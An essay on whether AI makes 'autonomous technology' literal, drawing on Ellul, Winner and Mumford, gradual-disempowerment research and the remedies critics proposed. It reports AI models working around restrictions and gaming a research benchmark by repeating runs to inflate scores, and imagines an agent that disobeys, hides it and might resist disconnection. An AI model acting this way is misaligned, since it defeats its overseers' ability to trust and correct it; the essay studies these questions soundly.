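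In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform the economy over decades, and think people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that a new capability changes nothing until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Their forecast doesn't require AI to stop improving, so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't refute it.

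One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggests that some of these steps can be very quick. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. They report that use rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. A company can change the habits of hundreds of millions of users overnight, faster than hospitals and courts can change their own.

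Gradual disempowerment could also happen if adoption is slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive slowly at first without AI being like earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues would still have to dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people will stay in control, which relies on institutions continuing to want people in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can decide how to use AI, but they have little more faith than Mechanize in anyone's ability to stop its spread. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's dangers set it apart from earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that restricting what companies release would gain a few months at most, because rivals and openly published models catch up.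 They would rather put the effort into defences, such as better security for hospitals and power grids. Like Barnett and colleagues, they cite the US government's failure to contain encryption software in the 1990s.

### Resistance in late 2026

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). This is the kind of organised resistance that Jedlička expects, and it came before any mass unemployment. But the opponents complained about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). They objected more to the local effects of data centres than to a loss of influence over society.

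The votes will probably move construction elsewhere more than they slow it, though one month is too short to know. A data centre can serve customers hundreds of miles away, so a company that loses one town can try the next, and people in the first town can keep using AI. The industry did win in Harwood, North Dakota. If most towns refused, sites would become scarce and expensive, and building would slow everywhere. The towns that refused have given up some tax revenue, but no rival will eliminate them for it.

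California did slow adoption. On 11 November it barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the whole country, so one state's rule spread instead of sending the cars elsewhere. The slowdown was partial, because Waymo still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*

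An earlier case in California did move business to another company, but not to a less careful one. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year, and Waymo kept growing. This counts against the idea that competition always rewards the company that gives machines the most freedom, because the regulator penalized carelessness. It doesn't help taxi drivers, however, because California was deciding how safely a machine must drive, not whether it should replace a person.

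The European Union has more power than any town or state, but has not yet used it to keep a general-purpose model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. So far there is no sign that these powers have slowed adoption or moved it elsewhere.

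Italy tried something similar in 2023, when its data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The service came back after OpenAI made changes to privacy and age checks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. The ban covered only one country and was easy to evade, but OpenAI still changed its product. The EU has about 450 million people, so its threat is harder to ignore. A company might treat a 3% fine as a cost of doing business, but it would lose far more by giving up the European market.

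## Do AI agents make technological autonomy literal?

Waymo's cars choose their own lanes and speeds, but California could still order them off the freeways. Most people would call such a car autonomous, but it is a poor example of what Ellul and Winner meant by autonomous technology, because an official stopped it with an order. AI agents can now work for hours without instructions. Whether that makes technology literally autonomous depends on what autonomy means.

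### Three meanings of autonomy

Systemic autonomy, in which nobody steers the overall course of technology, does not require intelligent machines. Agent autonomy belongs to a single artefact and comes in degrees. In 1954 the German engineer Hermann Schmidt ranked artefacts by how much agent autonomy they had. Sun and Gualeni (2025) summarise his ranking in *Between Puppet and Actor*. Tools, such as hammers, do nothing until somebody uses them. Machines, such as water mills, do the work but need an operator. Automata regulate themselves, but people still have to design and maintain them. Sun and Gualeni place today's AI agents between a puppet and an actor, who can improvise but follows a director.

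Philosophers often use the word for something more demanding, choosing one's own ends. For Immanuel Kant, a will was autonomous if it followed laws that it gave to itself. An automatic pilot falls far short of this. It has some agent autonomy, because it corrects the plane's course without anyone having to notice a drift, but it doesn't choose where the plane is going. Ellul quoted a writer of his day, Pierre de Latil, who explained that the drift itself triggers the correction and that the purpose is "artificially built into the machine".

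Winner noticed how strange it is to apply Kant's word to technology. If technology is autonomous, no outside law governs it, not even human will, which one would expect to govern it. Ellul concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." That may be true of systemic autonomy, but a machine can gain agent autonomy without reducing anyone else's. For example, an autopilot that holds a plane level doesn't make the passengers less free.

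### The charge of animism

Critics accused Ellul and others like him of something like animism, the belief that objects have souls or wills. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would "develop a volition of their own" and turn people into their servants. Seymour Melman, who studied military spending, had a more practical complaint. He wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of a Frankenstein weapons system makes it harder to do anything about the weapons because it draws attention away from the officials who order them.

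Winner granted that these criticisms made a great deal of sense. He responded in "Autonomy and Animism", a section of *Autonomous Technology*, by asking where the apparent life in machines comes from. He concluded that it is human life that people have transferred into the things they make.

One of his examples is Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which engineers record a skilled machinist's movements on tape and then no longer need him. Later, in a bar, the machinist watches a player piano and says you can almost see a ghost sitting there, playing his heart out. The tape holds his skill and he no longer decides when to use it, though neither the tape nor the piano has a will.

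Winner found the same idea in Karl Marx, who described the factory as a mechanical monster but insisted that it had a human master, the capitalist. Ellul thought this master had become unnecessary and that a ruling class merely has, in Winner's words, "a comfortable seat for the ride".

When Ellul wrote that technique "pursues its own course", Winner took him to be describing people who had built their lives around methods and machines until they could hardly act without them. Winner also pointed out that social scientists talk about "society" and "bureaucracy" in much the same way. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, agrees that Ellul did not literally mean that technique exists apart from the people and machines that carry it out. Where possible, Heystee rewrites Ellul's claims so that people perform the technical operations.

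This answers Kateb well, because the thesis never needed machines with wills, but it answers Melman less well, because a metaphor that leaves people out can also shield them from blame. Winner himself mentions that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly excused the Nazi regime's crimes by blaming runaway technology. Whether people control a particular machine is a question of fact, and Ellul's way of writing makes it easy to forget to ask.

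Stories about living machines could also offer insight into institutions. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a vast Machine for everything. One of them says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die." The Machine could do so without hating anyone. This remark is an early version of the idea that being needed protects people.

### The argument from agents

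AI agents might seem to make Winner's answer unnecessary. Someone who thinks they do could argue as follows.

1. The charge of animism rests on the fact that machines don't choose what to do.
2. AI agents do choose, at least among means. An agent that someone asks to repair a program decides which files to read, what to change and when to stop.
3. Some of their choices are ones that neither their makers nor their users wanted.
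4. Firms and governments are giving agents more of the work that settles which technologies people build and use.
5. The course of technology will therefore depend on what machines choose, and "technology follows its own course" will be a plain description.

There is good evidence that agents sometimes do things nobody wanted. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

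Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, denies that AI systems choose anything. He argues that real agency requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and responsibility for the result, whereas these systems only carry out purposes that somebody else has set. ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question because its developers built in some randomness. Engineers first used "autonomous" for machines with slightly more flexibility than an assembly line in how they reached a set goal, so Rehak would call a self-driving car "automated". He also thinks that describing these systems as agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them, which repeats Melman's complaint.

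Rehak is right about responsibility. He is probably also right that today's agents don't choose their own ends in Kant's sense, though consciousness is hard to test for. But his claim that every existing system is useful only within a specific task area is out of date, because models can now write software, run experiments and report the results.

A goal that people set can still lead a system to do something they didn't want. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better method of training AI. Both struggled, then repeated almost identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that both had recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Anthropic's Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints",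 meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well.

Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, people set the goal and still didn't get what they had asked for. Similarly, few employers would say that a salesman who invents orders to meet a target he didn't choose was only carrying out instructions.

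So agents do choose, in the modest sense the argument needs, but its conclusion doesn't follow. A shipping company can decide which ports to serve while its captains choose the routes, and people could likewise direct an economy in which machines choose all the means. Whether they can depends on factors the argument omits, such as how hard firms compete and who can give orders to whom. Two imaginary cases help separate these factors from the agents' behaviour.

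### A country of obedient agents

In the first case, agents run every firm and government office in a country, and they obey perfectly. Each owner tells her agent to keep the firm profitable and within the law.

One owner wants to keep her human designers because she likes their work. Her agent correctly warns her that she will have to raise her prices by a fifth, then carries out the order. Two years later, a rival has taken most of her customers. A minister asks for a law that would slow everything down. His agent drafts it overnight and attaches an honest forecast that investment would move abroad, so he shelves the draft. In polls, most people, including most owners, say they preferred the country as it was ten years ago.

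Anyone there can easily switch off their own agent, but nobody can switch off everyone else's. The country has systemic autonomy even though no machine in it has ever disobeyed. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same possibility, that people could lose influence without any AI seeking power.

These people might simply order their agents to negotiate a common rule, and agents that bargain quickly and keep their word might make agreement easier than it has ever been. The case therefore works only if something else prevents an agreement, such as rivalry with other countries or a few owners who are doing well and can block it. If one person could command all the agents, the country would have a dictator. Melman would then be right that people were the captives of another person, and it would be wrong to say that nobody was in control.

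Making AI obedient is still very valuable, since the owner and the minister at least got honest forecasts. But each obedient agent follows its own user's instructions, and those instructions may together produce a result that none of the users wanted.

### A disobedient agent in a port

In the second case, a port uses an agent to schedule its ships. To make the case as hard as possible, suppose the agent really has chosen a goal of its own and prefers a full harbour to a profitable one. It ignores an order to turn ships away and hides this for a week. Then the harbour master finds out, disconnects it, and runs the port from paper lists until the supplier sends a replacement. The regulator warns other ports, which check their own agents.

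This agent is more autonomous than any in the obedient country, but people lose only a week's profit at one port and keep control of the course of technology.

The harbour master might instead leave the agent running if nobody at the port remembered how to work from paper lists and forty ships full of food were waiting outside. But he would do so because the port can't operate without the agent, and he would have had the same trouble replacing an obedient one. The agent's disobedience makes this dependence more dangerous but doesn't cause it.

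If the agent could stop anyone from disconnecting it and went on to take over the country, people would have lost control because of one machine's autonomy. Many AI researchers fear this disaster most. But the critics of autonomous technology described technology that nobody directs, and here the agent would direct it, as the new, nonhuman master of Marx's mechanical monster.

Agent autonomy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for systemic autonomy, but it can contribute to it. Agents can act before a parliament can meet, and they can replace employees who might have refused an order.

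Heystee draws a stronger conclusion from Ellul. He argues that technology is already out of control because society pursues efficiency instead of human ends, and that people who worry about rogue AI have overlooked this. He is right that technology could escape control without a rogue machine. But the treaty that saved the ozone layer and Austria's vote to leave a finished nuclear plant switched off suggest that it hasn't done so yet. Even if it has, a disobedient AI could still make things much worse.

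### Does technology now build itself?

Ellul's most literal-sounding claim was that technique augments itself, growing almost without human decision. Winner explained that people everywhere seek and welcome technical improvements, and have built organisations to produce more. Each advance also makes others possible, often in several fields, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. The possible next steps therefore multiply, and Ellul thought that technical progress as a whole was geometric. He argued that once the conditions for a discovery exist, almost anyone who works on the problem will solve it.

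The physicist Werner Heisenberg came to a similar view in 1945, when he and other captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima. He said that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, perhaps Fermi or Joliot would have done so a few years later. He concluded that a discoverer bears no more responsibility for the consequences than anyone else who might have made the discovery. This seems too generous, because delaying the atomic bomb by a few years would have mattered a great deal in 1945.

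Winner thought Ellul was wrong to see research as neat, linear accumulation, because it is full of conflict and changes of direction. He also explained self-augmentation in ordinary terms, as "the ongoing work of thousands of individuals". Ellul accepted that human beings are "always necessary", but wrote that "literally anyone can do the job, provided he is trained to it."

Ellul claimed that technology augments itself, but he thought people would always be necessary to the process. If AI could do the research that produces better AI, technology would go beyond his claim by augmenting itself without them. Several groups have tried to measure how close AI is to doing this research.

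METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

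Estimates for such long tasks are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But the trend is very steep. Cotra, who works at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 in January and already thought them much too conservative by early March.

Models do less well when answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ellul thought it hardly mattered who decided what to work on next, but AI still falls short at this kind of judgement.

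In the Epoch AI experiment, two models each attempted a whole research project, with 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

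Owen and Bye report that two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still could not fully match it. So the models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

An earlier test had a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that agents performed poorly on open-ended research, though it isn't clear whether this will hold up progress. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

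### What the companies have found

These experiments test AI working alone, but companies use it alongside staff. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

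A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly, and people take as long as before over the rest. The work then goes

1/(1 − f)

times as fast. If AI handled 12% of the changes alone and people spent as long as ever on the other 88%, development would be only about 1.14 times as fast. Doubling the speed would mean handing over half the work, and a tenfold increase would take nine-tenths of it. (The real gain could be larger, because AI also saves people time on the changes they work on together.) As long as any of the work is left to people, they limit how fast the whole can go.

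The evidence from companies has changed since October. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

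Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even with full access, it is hard to separate AI's contribution from the effects of human effort and extra computing power, as METR (2026) explained in July.

AI now does much of the work of AI research and probably speeds it up considerably in at least one leading company, but people still provide a lot of the direction. Ellul's claim that technical progress no longer depends on decisive human intervention is not yet literally true, though it is much closer to being so than when he made it.

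What those people are steering also matters. An engineer at Google DeepMind may correct an AI's code every day but have no say in whether the company trains its next model. Her managers may feel they have no choice either while their rivals are training theirs. But a company whose AI did all its research would still need chips and electricity, and a willing government could cut off both.

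## What remedies did the critics propose, and how did they fare?

In 1977, Winner proposed that people deliberately disconnect technologies and study what happens. A government that cut off an AI company's electricity would be using an extreme form of this method. Winner had little faith in remedies, and wrote that most of them, including Ellul's, seemed trivial compared with the problem. None of the remedies has changed the overall course of technology, but several worked on a small scale, and some of the same ideas have returned as proposals for AI.

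### Treating technology as law

Winner thought ordinary reformers, such as environmentalists and consumer groups, asked too little. They wanted to know what a technology's risks and costs were and who should bear them. He wanted people to debate the technology itself as a kind of legislation. Modern people, he wrote, treat technology much as the American founders would have treated their constitution if they had slept through the convention of 1787.

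He suggested three tests. Non-experts should be able to understand the systems that affect them, people should be able to change those systems later, and a system that makes people more dependent on it is worse than one that doesn't. In the hypothetical town, the bus does well on all three. Anyone can read the timetable, the council can move a stop, and a passenger who gives up the bus can still walk to the shop. The ring road and its supermarket pass only the first test.

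Used alone, the tests would reject too much. Many people with diabetes depend completely on insulin and couldn't explain how it is made, but they are much better off with it. The tests work better for comparing two ways of doing the same job.

No government adopted the critics' remedies as a set. Winner admitted that his proposals had "overtones of utopianism", partly because existing technologies occupy the space and use the resources that new ones would need. He also thought that even people who wanted a different kind of technology didn't know how to build it.

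### Unplugging things to learn from them

Winner's answer to this ignorance was epistemological Luddism, which meant disconnecting a system to learn what depends on it. A group would agree in advance to do without cars or television for a while. Its members would record their discomfort as evidence, then decide whether to take the technology back and on what terms. An office or school could disconnect one important link in the same way. The simplest version is to leave a system unrepaired when it breaks. Winner ruled out smashing machines or endangering anyone, and thought that nobody had practised the method, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman.

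Researchers have since done something very similar, for example by paying people to give up AI for two weeks. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and felt slightly happier. Afterwards they used Facebook about a fifth less than people who had stayed on it. This is close to what Winner hoped for, since people learned what the site had been doing for them and many then chose to use it less.

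Cities have tried the version in which the damage is left unrepaired. After an earthquake damaged San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway in 1989, the city tore it down and built a boulevard. In 2002 the transport researcher Sally Cairns and colleagues reviewed more than 70 cases in which road space had shrunk. In half of them, at least 11% of the traffic disappeared from the area. Some of the driving had happened only because the road was there, and planners could hardly have learned this while it was open.

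The method is hardest to use where its findings would be most valuable. A hospital can't safely switch off its records for a week, and a firm that gave up AI for a month while its rivals kept using it might lose customers for good. Accidents can provide some of the evidence. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals found out which of their services could run without those machines.

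### Small machines

Mumford wanted a return to small-scale, democratic technics. He also wanted a change of heart, which he compared to "a spontaneous religious conversion". Winner found the return to craftsmanship unconvincing because the world that had supported it was gone. He thought a revival would make only superficial changes to the existing order.

The economist E. F. Schumacher proposed a more practical version. He helped found the Intermediate Technology Development Group, a British charity, in 1966, and published *Small Is Beautiful* in 1973. If a poor country's traditional tools cost a symbolic £1 per worker and a modern factory's cost £1,000, he wanted tools that cost £100. They would make people more productive but still be cheap enough to buy and simple enough to repair. This approach became known as appropriate technology.

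One of the movement's best results was the treadle pump, which a farmer works with the feet to water a small plot in the dry season. Farmers in Bangladesh bought more than a million of them between the 1980s and about 2000. Many later switched to small diesel pumps. This was consistent with Schumacher's aim of helping poor people become more productive, but it is discouraging for anyone who hoped, like Mumford, that small technology could compete with larger machines. In richer places the movement depended on political support. California opened an Office of Appropriate Technology in 1976, and a new governor closed it seven years later.

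Ivan Illich proposed firmer limits. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he called a tool convivial if people could easily use it, as often or as seldom as they liked, for their own purposes. He wanted communities to vote on limits for tools that had grown too powerful. Speed was one of his examples. He calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car and earning the money to pay for it, and traveled 7,500 miles, an average of less than five miles an hour.

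No country adopted limits as strict as Illich wanted. But his book influenced Lee Felsenstein, who designed one of the first commercially successful portable computers and wanted users to be able to understand and repair their machines. Early personal computers came close to this ideal. Their owners later grew dependent on a few companies' networks, as Ellul had feared.

### Walking out

Mumford ended *The Pentagon of Power* by promising that the gates of the technocratic prison would open "as soon as we choose to walk out". Many young Americans were already trying to do so, founding thousands of communes in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but most lasted only a few years. Winner thought the wider counterculture had changed clothes, music and drugs, and he observed that managers began to wear bell-bottoms and medallions. But he thought it had left the basic structures of life alone.

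The Amish have done much better. These Christian communities decide together which technologies to allow, largely by asking how each would affect family and community life. There are now more than 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles about every twenty years. Their success shows that people can refuse many technologies and still flourish. But it hasn't slowed anybody else's adoption of cars or computers, and it depends on outside customers and a tolerant state. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents keep their children out of high school.

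People can also withdraw to put pressure on a system, but this pressure weakens when the system no longer needs them. Suppose a worker brings in 100 a day for her firm and costs it 60, so the firm makes 40 from her work.

| What the firm can do if she walks out | Its daily profit from the job | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the job undone | 0 | −40 |
| Hire a replacement for 70 | 30 | −10 |
| Use AI that costs 20 | 80 | +40 |

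In the last row, her protest helps the firm. A strike by all the workers would fail in the same way if the AI could replace them all. Mumford's prisoners could still walk out, but the prison would run well without them. Leaving might improve their own lives if they had land and food, but it would no longer give them power over the people or machines they left behind.

### Ellul on the Aquitaine coast

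*The Technological Society* offers very little remedy. Ellul put more of his answers in his theological books, which he wanted people to read alongside works like this one, as the *Foreword* to his *Presence in the Modern World* explains. He wanted people first to become aware of how far technique shaped them. Then they could practise an ethics of non-power, which means choosing not to do everything one can. He also extended conscientious objection from military service to "all the demands and obligations imposed by our society", in a passage reproduced in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* (2023).

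Ellul had held similar views since his youth. Roy's *Ecological Personalism* describes a 1935 manifesto in which Ellul and his friend Bernard Charbonneau called for an "ascetic civilization", with a basic living for everyone and an end to the craving for material enjoyment. They led discussion camps in the Pyrenees, and decades later considered starting a college to study the effects of science and industry, but felt too old. Ellul also tried to reform French Protestantism, but achieved only a partial reform of theological studies, in 1973, according to the Musée protestant's *Jacques Ellul (1912-1994)*.

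Anyone who practises non-power gives something up. A believer may accept that loss as a matter of faith, whatever the result, but a company director who accepted it would soon have to explain the decision to shareholders.

Ellul's campaigning is easier to evaluate. According to the preface to *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book of interviews with him, he summed up his life's work as "Think globally and act locally." For him, acting locally meant the Atlantic coast near Bordeaux, where the French state set up a mission in 1967 to develop tourism. According to AUDAP's *Première politique d'aménagement touristique du littoral aquitain*, a history by a regional planning agency, the mission's 1972 plan divided the coast into nine areas for building and seven for nature. It aimed for 575,000 tourist beds and a pleasure canal linking the coastal lakes.

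From 1973 to 1977, Charbonneau chaired a committee to defend the coast, with Ellul's help. *The Ecological Praxis of Bernard Charbonneau* recounts that he accused the mission of talking about ecology while pursuing growth at any cost, and called the scheme a colonisation from Paris.

Much of the plan failed. In December 1974 the government cut the target to 440,000 beds. Builders finished only a short stretch of the canal. Officials soon blocked it because an amateur naturalist had found algae typical of polluted water spreading into a lake that supplied drinking water. The state also created several nature reserves.

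It's hard to say how much of this the protesters achieved. AUDAP blames the mission's difficulties after 1978 on both local opposition and the economic crisis. Davant and Froidefond (2018) wrote *L'aménagement de la côte aquitaine* for an environmental federation that also fought the plan and had every reason to claim a victory, yet they conclude that the coast escaped the worst largely because of the downturn after the second oil shock. The naturalist who found the algae belonged to their federation, so Ellul's committee can't take the main credit for closing the canal.

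Later events in France weaken the case for local control. In 1983 communes gained the power to make their own building plans, but AUDAP reports that they had little money and struggled to resist developers. A tax on building permits funded the protection of natural areas, so a commune that wanted more money to protect nature had a reason to let people build on it. Davant and Froidefond write that by 2018 a public body had counted 5,800 homes at risk on the coast, where mayors had allowed building on the dunes with the state's approval. Many local councils had their own reasons to build once the central government gave them more control, although Charbonneau had presented local society as living in balance with nature.

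### Asking experts, citizens and users

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to inform its decisions, with a governing board split equally between the two parties. The office produced about 750 reports. A 1983 report found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress stopped most private employers from using them. Winner had doubts about technology assessment because he thought weighing costs and benefits missed the ways technology reshapes everyday life.

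Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans had won both houses and promised to cut spending. The cut saved about $22 million a year from a federal budget of roughly $1.5 trillion. The law that created the office is still in force. The OTA could tell legislators what a technology might do, but it had no voters or independent funding to protect it once Congress no longer wanted its advice.

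From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences, in which around fifteen citizens without special knowledge prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint report. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament declined to fund work on animals in its first biotechnology research programme. After another, in 1989, it rejected food irradiation except for dried spices. These were small decisions, but citizens influenced them before an industry had grown up around the technology.

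Like the OTA, the conferences had influence only while politicians chose to listen, and the method did not transfer easily to other countries. The political scientist David Guston found that the first American conference, held near Boston in 1997, taught its participants a good deal but had no real effect on policy. The Danish government ended its regular funding of the Board in 2011, and the Board continued as a private foundation.

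The philosopher Andrew Feenberg placed more hope in users. From the 1990s he argued that people can redesign technology democratically from within. One of his examples was Minitel, the French network that Ellul had dismissed because people used it for games and jokes. Engineers had built Minitel to distribute information, and Feenberg saw those users turning it into a way to talk to each other.

His other main example was people with AIDS. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the US Food and Drug Administration, demanding faster access to experimental drugs. Within a year, some patients could get a promising drug without joining a clinical trial. The protests mattered, but researchers also needed patients' cooperation, because some patients in trials had been sharing their pills or having them tested to see whether they were placebos, which could ruin the results. Feenberg's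 method therefore has the same weakness as a strike, since users can reshape a technology most easily when its makers need their cooperation.

### The remedies of 2025

Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies for gradual disempowerment, many of which resemble older ones.

| Proposal | Nearest older remedy | Does acting alone carry a cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much influence people have | Technology assessment | Little, until somebody acts on the results |
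| Require AI output that people can understand | Winner's first test | Yes, if it makes the AI slower or weaker |
| Limit what AI may own or decide | Illich's limits on tools | Yes |
| Tax AI revenue to support people and their work | The basic living in the manifesto of 1935 | Yes, if companies can move |
| Make democracy faster and more representative | Consensus conferences | Little |
| Give people AI delegates | None | Probably not |

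The old obstacle applies most directly to limits and taxes, because rival countries may not adopt them, so Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination. Much like Winner in 1977, they lack, by their own admission, "a compelling positive vision" of a society that uses very capable AI and leaves people with real influence.

People have begun to try some of these ideas. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, published *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate conversations with the potential for distortion more highly than others. The study provides useful evidence about individuals, but it doesn't measure how many decisions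 AI makes inside companies and governments, which matters more to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

Some American states have set limits on AI. A Utah law of 2024 forbids the state to recognise AI as a legal person, which should stop an AI from owning property in its own name, but a company can still own the property and let an AI manage it. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. All health insurers in the state face the same rule, so none loses business to a local rival by obeying it. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a broader bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers.

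Governments have been slower to adopt taxes. South Korea came close to taxing automation in 2017, when it announced a cut of up to two percentage points in tax relief for companies that automate. This made automation slightly less attractive but raised no money from AI itself.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried a faster form of democracy in early 2025. In about a month, nearly 8,000 residents submitted some 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on them online more than a million times. AI then sorted the ideas and summarised where people agreed. This included far more people than a consensus conference, which involves fifteen. But the residents spent far less time on each question, and officials were as free to ignore them as Danish politicians had been.

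The newest proposal is AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. Anyone who used one would gain an advantage, so competition would help them spread, whereas it works against a ban or a tax. Companies already sell agents that shop and answer messages for their users, but representing someone's political interests is much harder, partly because many people haven't decided what they want.

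Ellul would probably have objected to delegates, since he regarded machines that mediate between people and technology as more technique. They would also do badly on Winner's test of dependency. A tenant whose delegate negotiates with the landlord's might get a lower rent than she could have won herself, but after ten years she might not know how to negotiate without it, and its supplier could raise its price or change what it argued for.

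## Why did AI risk thinkers find these ideas again instead of inheriting them?

Ellul rejected the idea of machines as mediators between people and technology decades before anyone proposed AI delegates. Kulveit and colleagues don't mention him, and the seventy or so works they cite include nothing by Mumford or Winner either.

The most likely reason is that most writers on AI risk trained in fields that don't teach these books, and the scholars of technology who did know them were telling students that the books were mistaken. Some of the older ideas still reached the newer writers indirectly, often without the critics' names.

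### What the newer writers cite

Kulveit and colleagues read well beyond computer science. They cite Marshall McLuhan on printing and the sociologist Anthony Giddens on how people and institutions shape each other. They also cite Dafoe's 2015 article, which discusses all three critics, so at least one of them has probably seen the names. They quote a 2021 paper by D. Leggett for an idea much like the megamachine, that corporations are "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Their list of seven fields that could help with the problem includes anthropology and cultural studies but not STS.

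One forerunner they do name is a 2002 paper on existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which includes a slow catastrophe in which competition erodes what people value. Bostrom imagined a future population in which some people spend part of their resources on hobbies that produce nothing, while those without hobbies grow faster. The hobbyists' share of the total shrinks even if property rights hold perfectly and they keep what they own, and if those rights fail, they may lose everything and die out. These two outcomes are very close to the later distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. A tax on everyone without hobbies could save the hobbyists, but only if no rival society refused to impose it, so Bostrom thought the world might need a single authority.

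None of the 104 references in Bostrom's paper is to any of the three critics, and many are to people who wrote hopefully about future technology. Bostrom had offered a draft for comment through the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, so some of his first readers were probably enthusiasts too.

A missing citation doesn't prove that a book was unread. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2016 post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander but not his much better-known essay on the same subject, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which at least one of the six had probably read.

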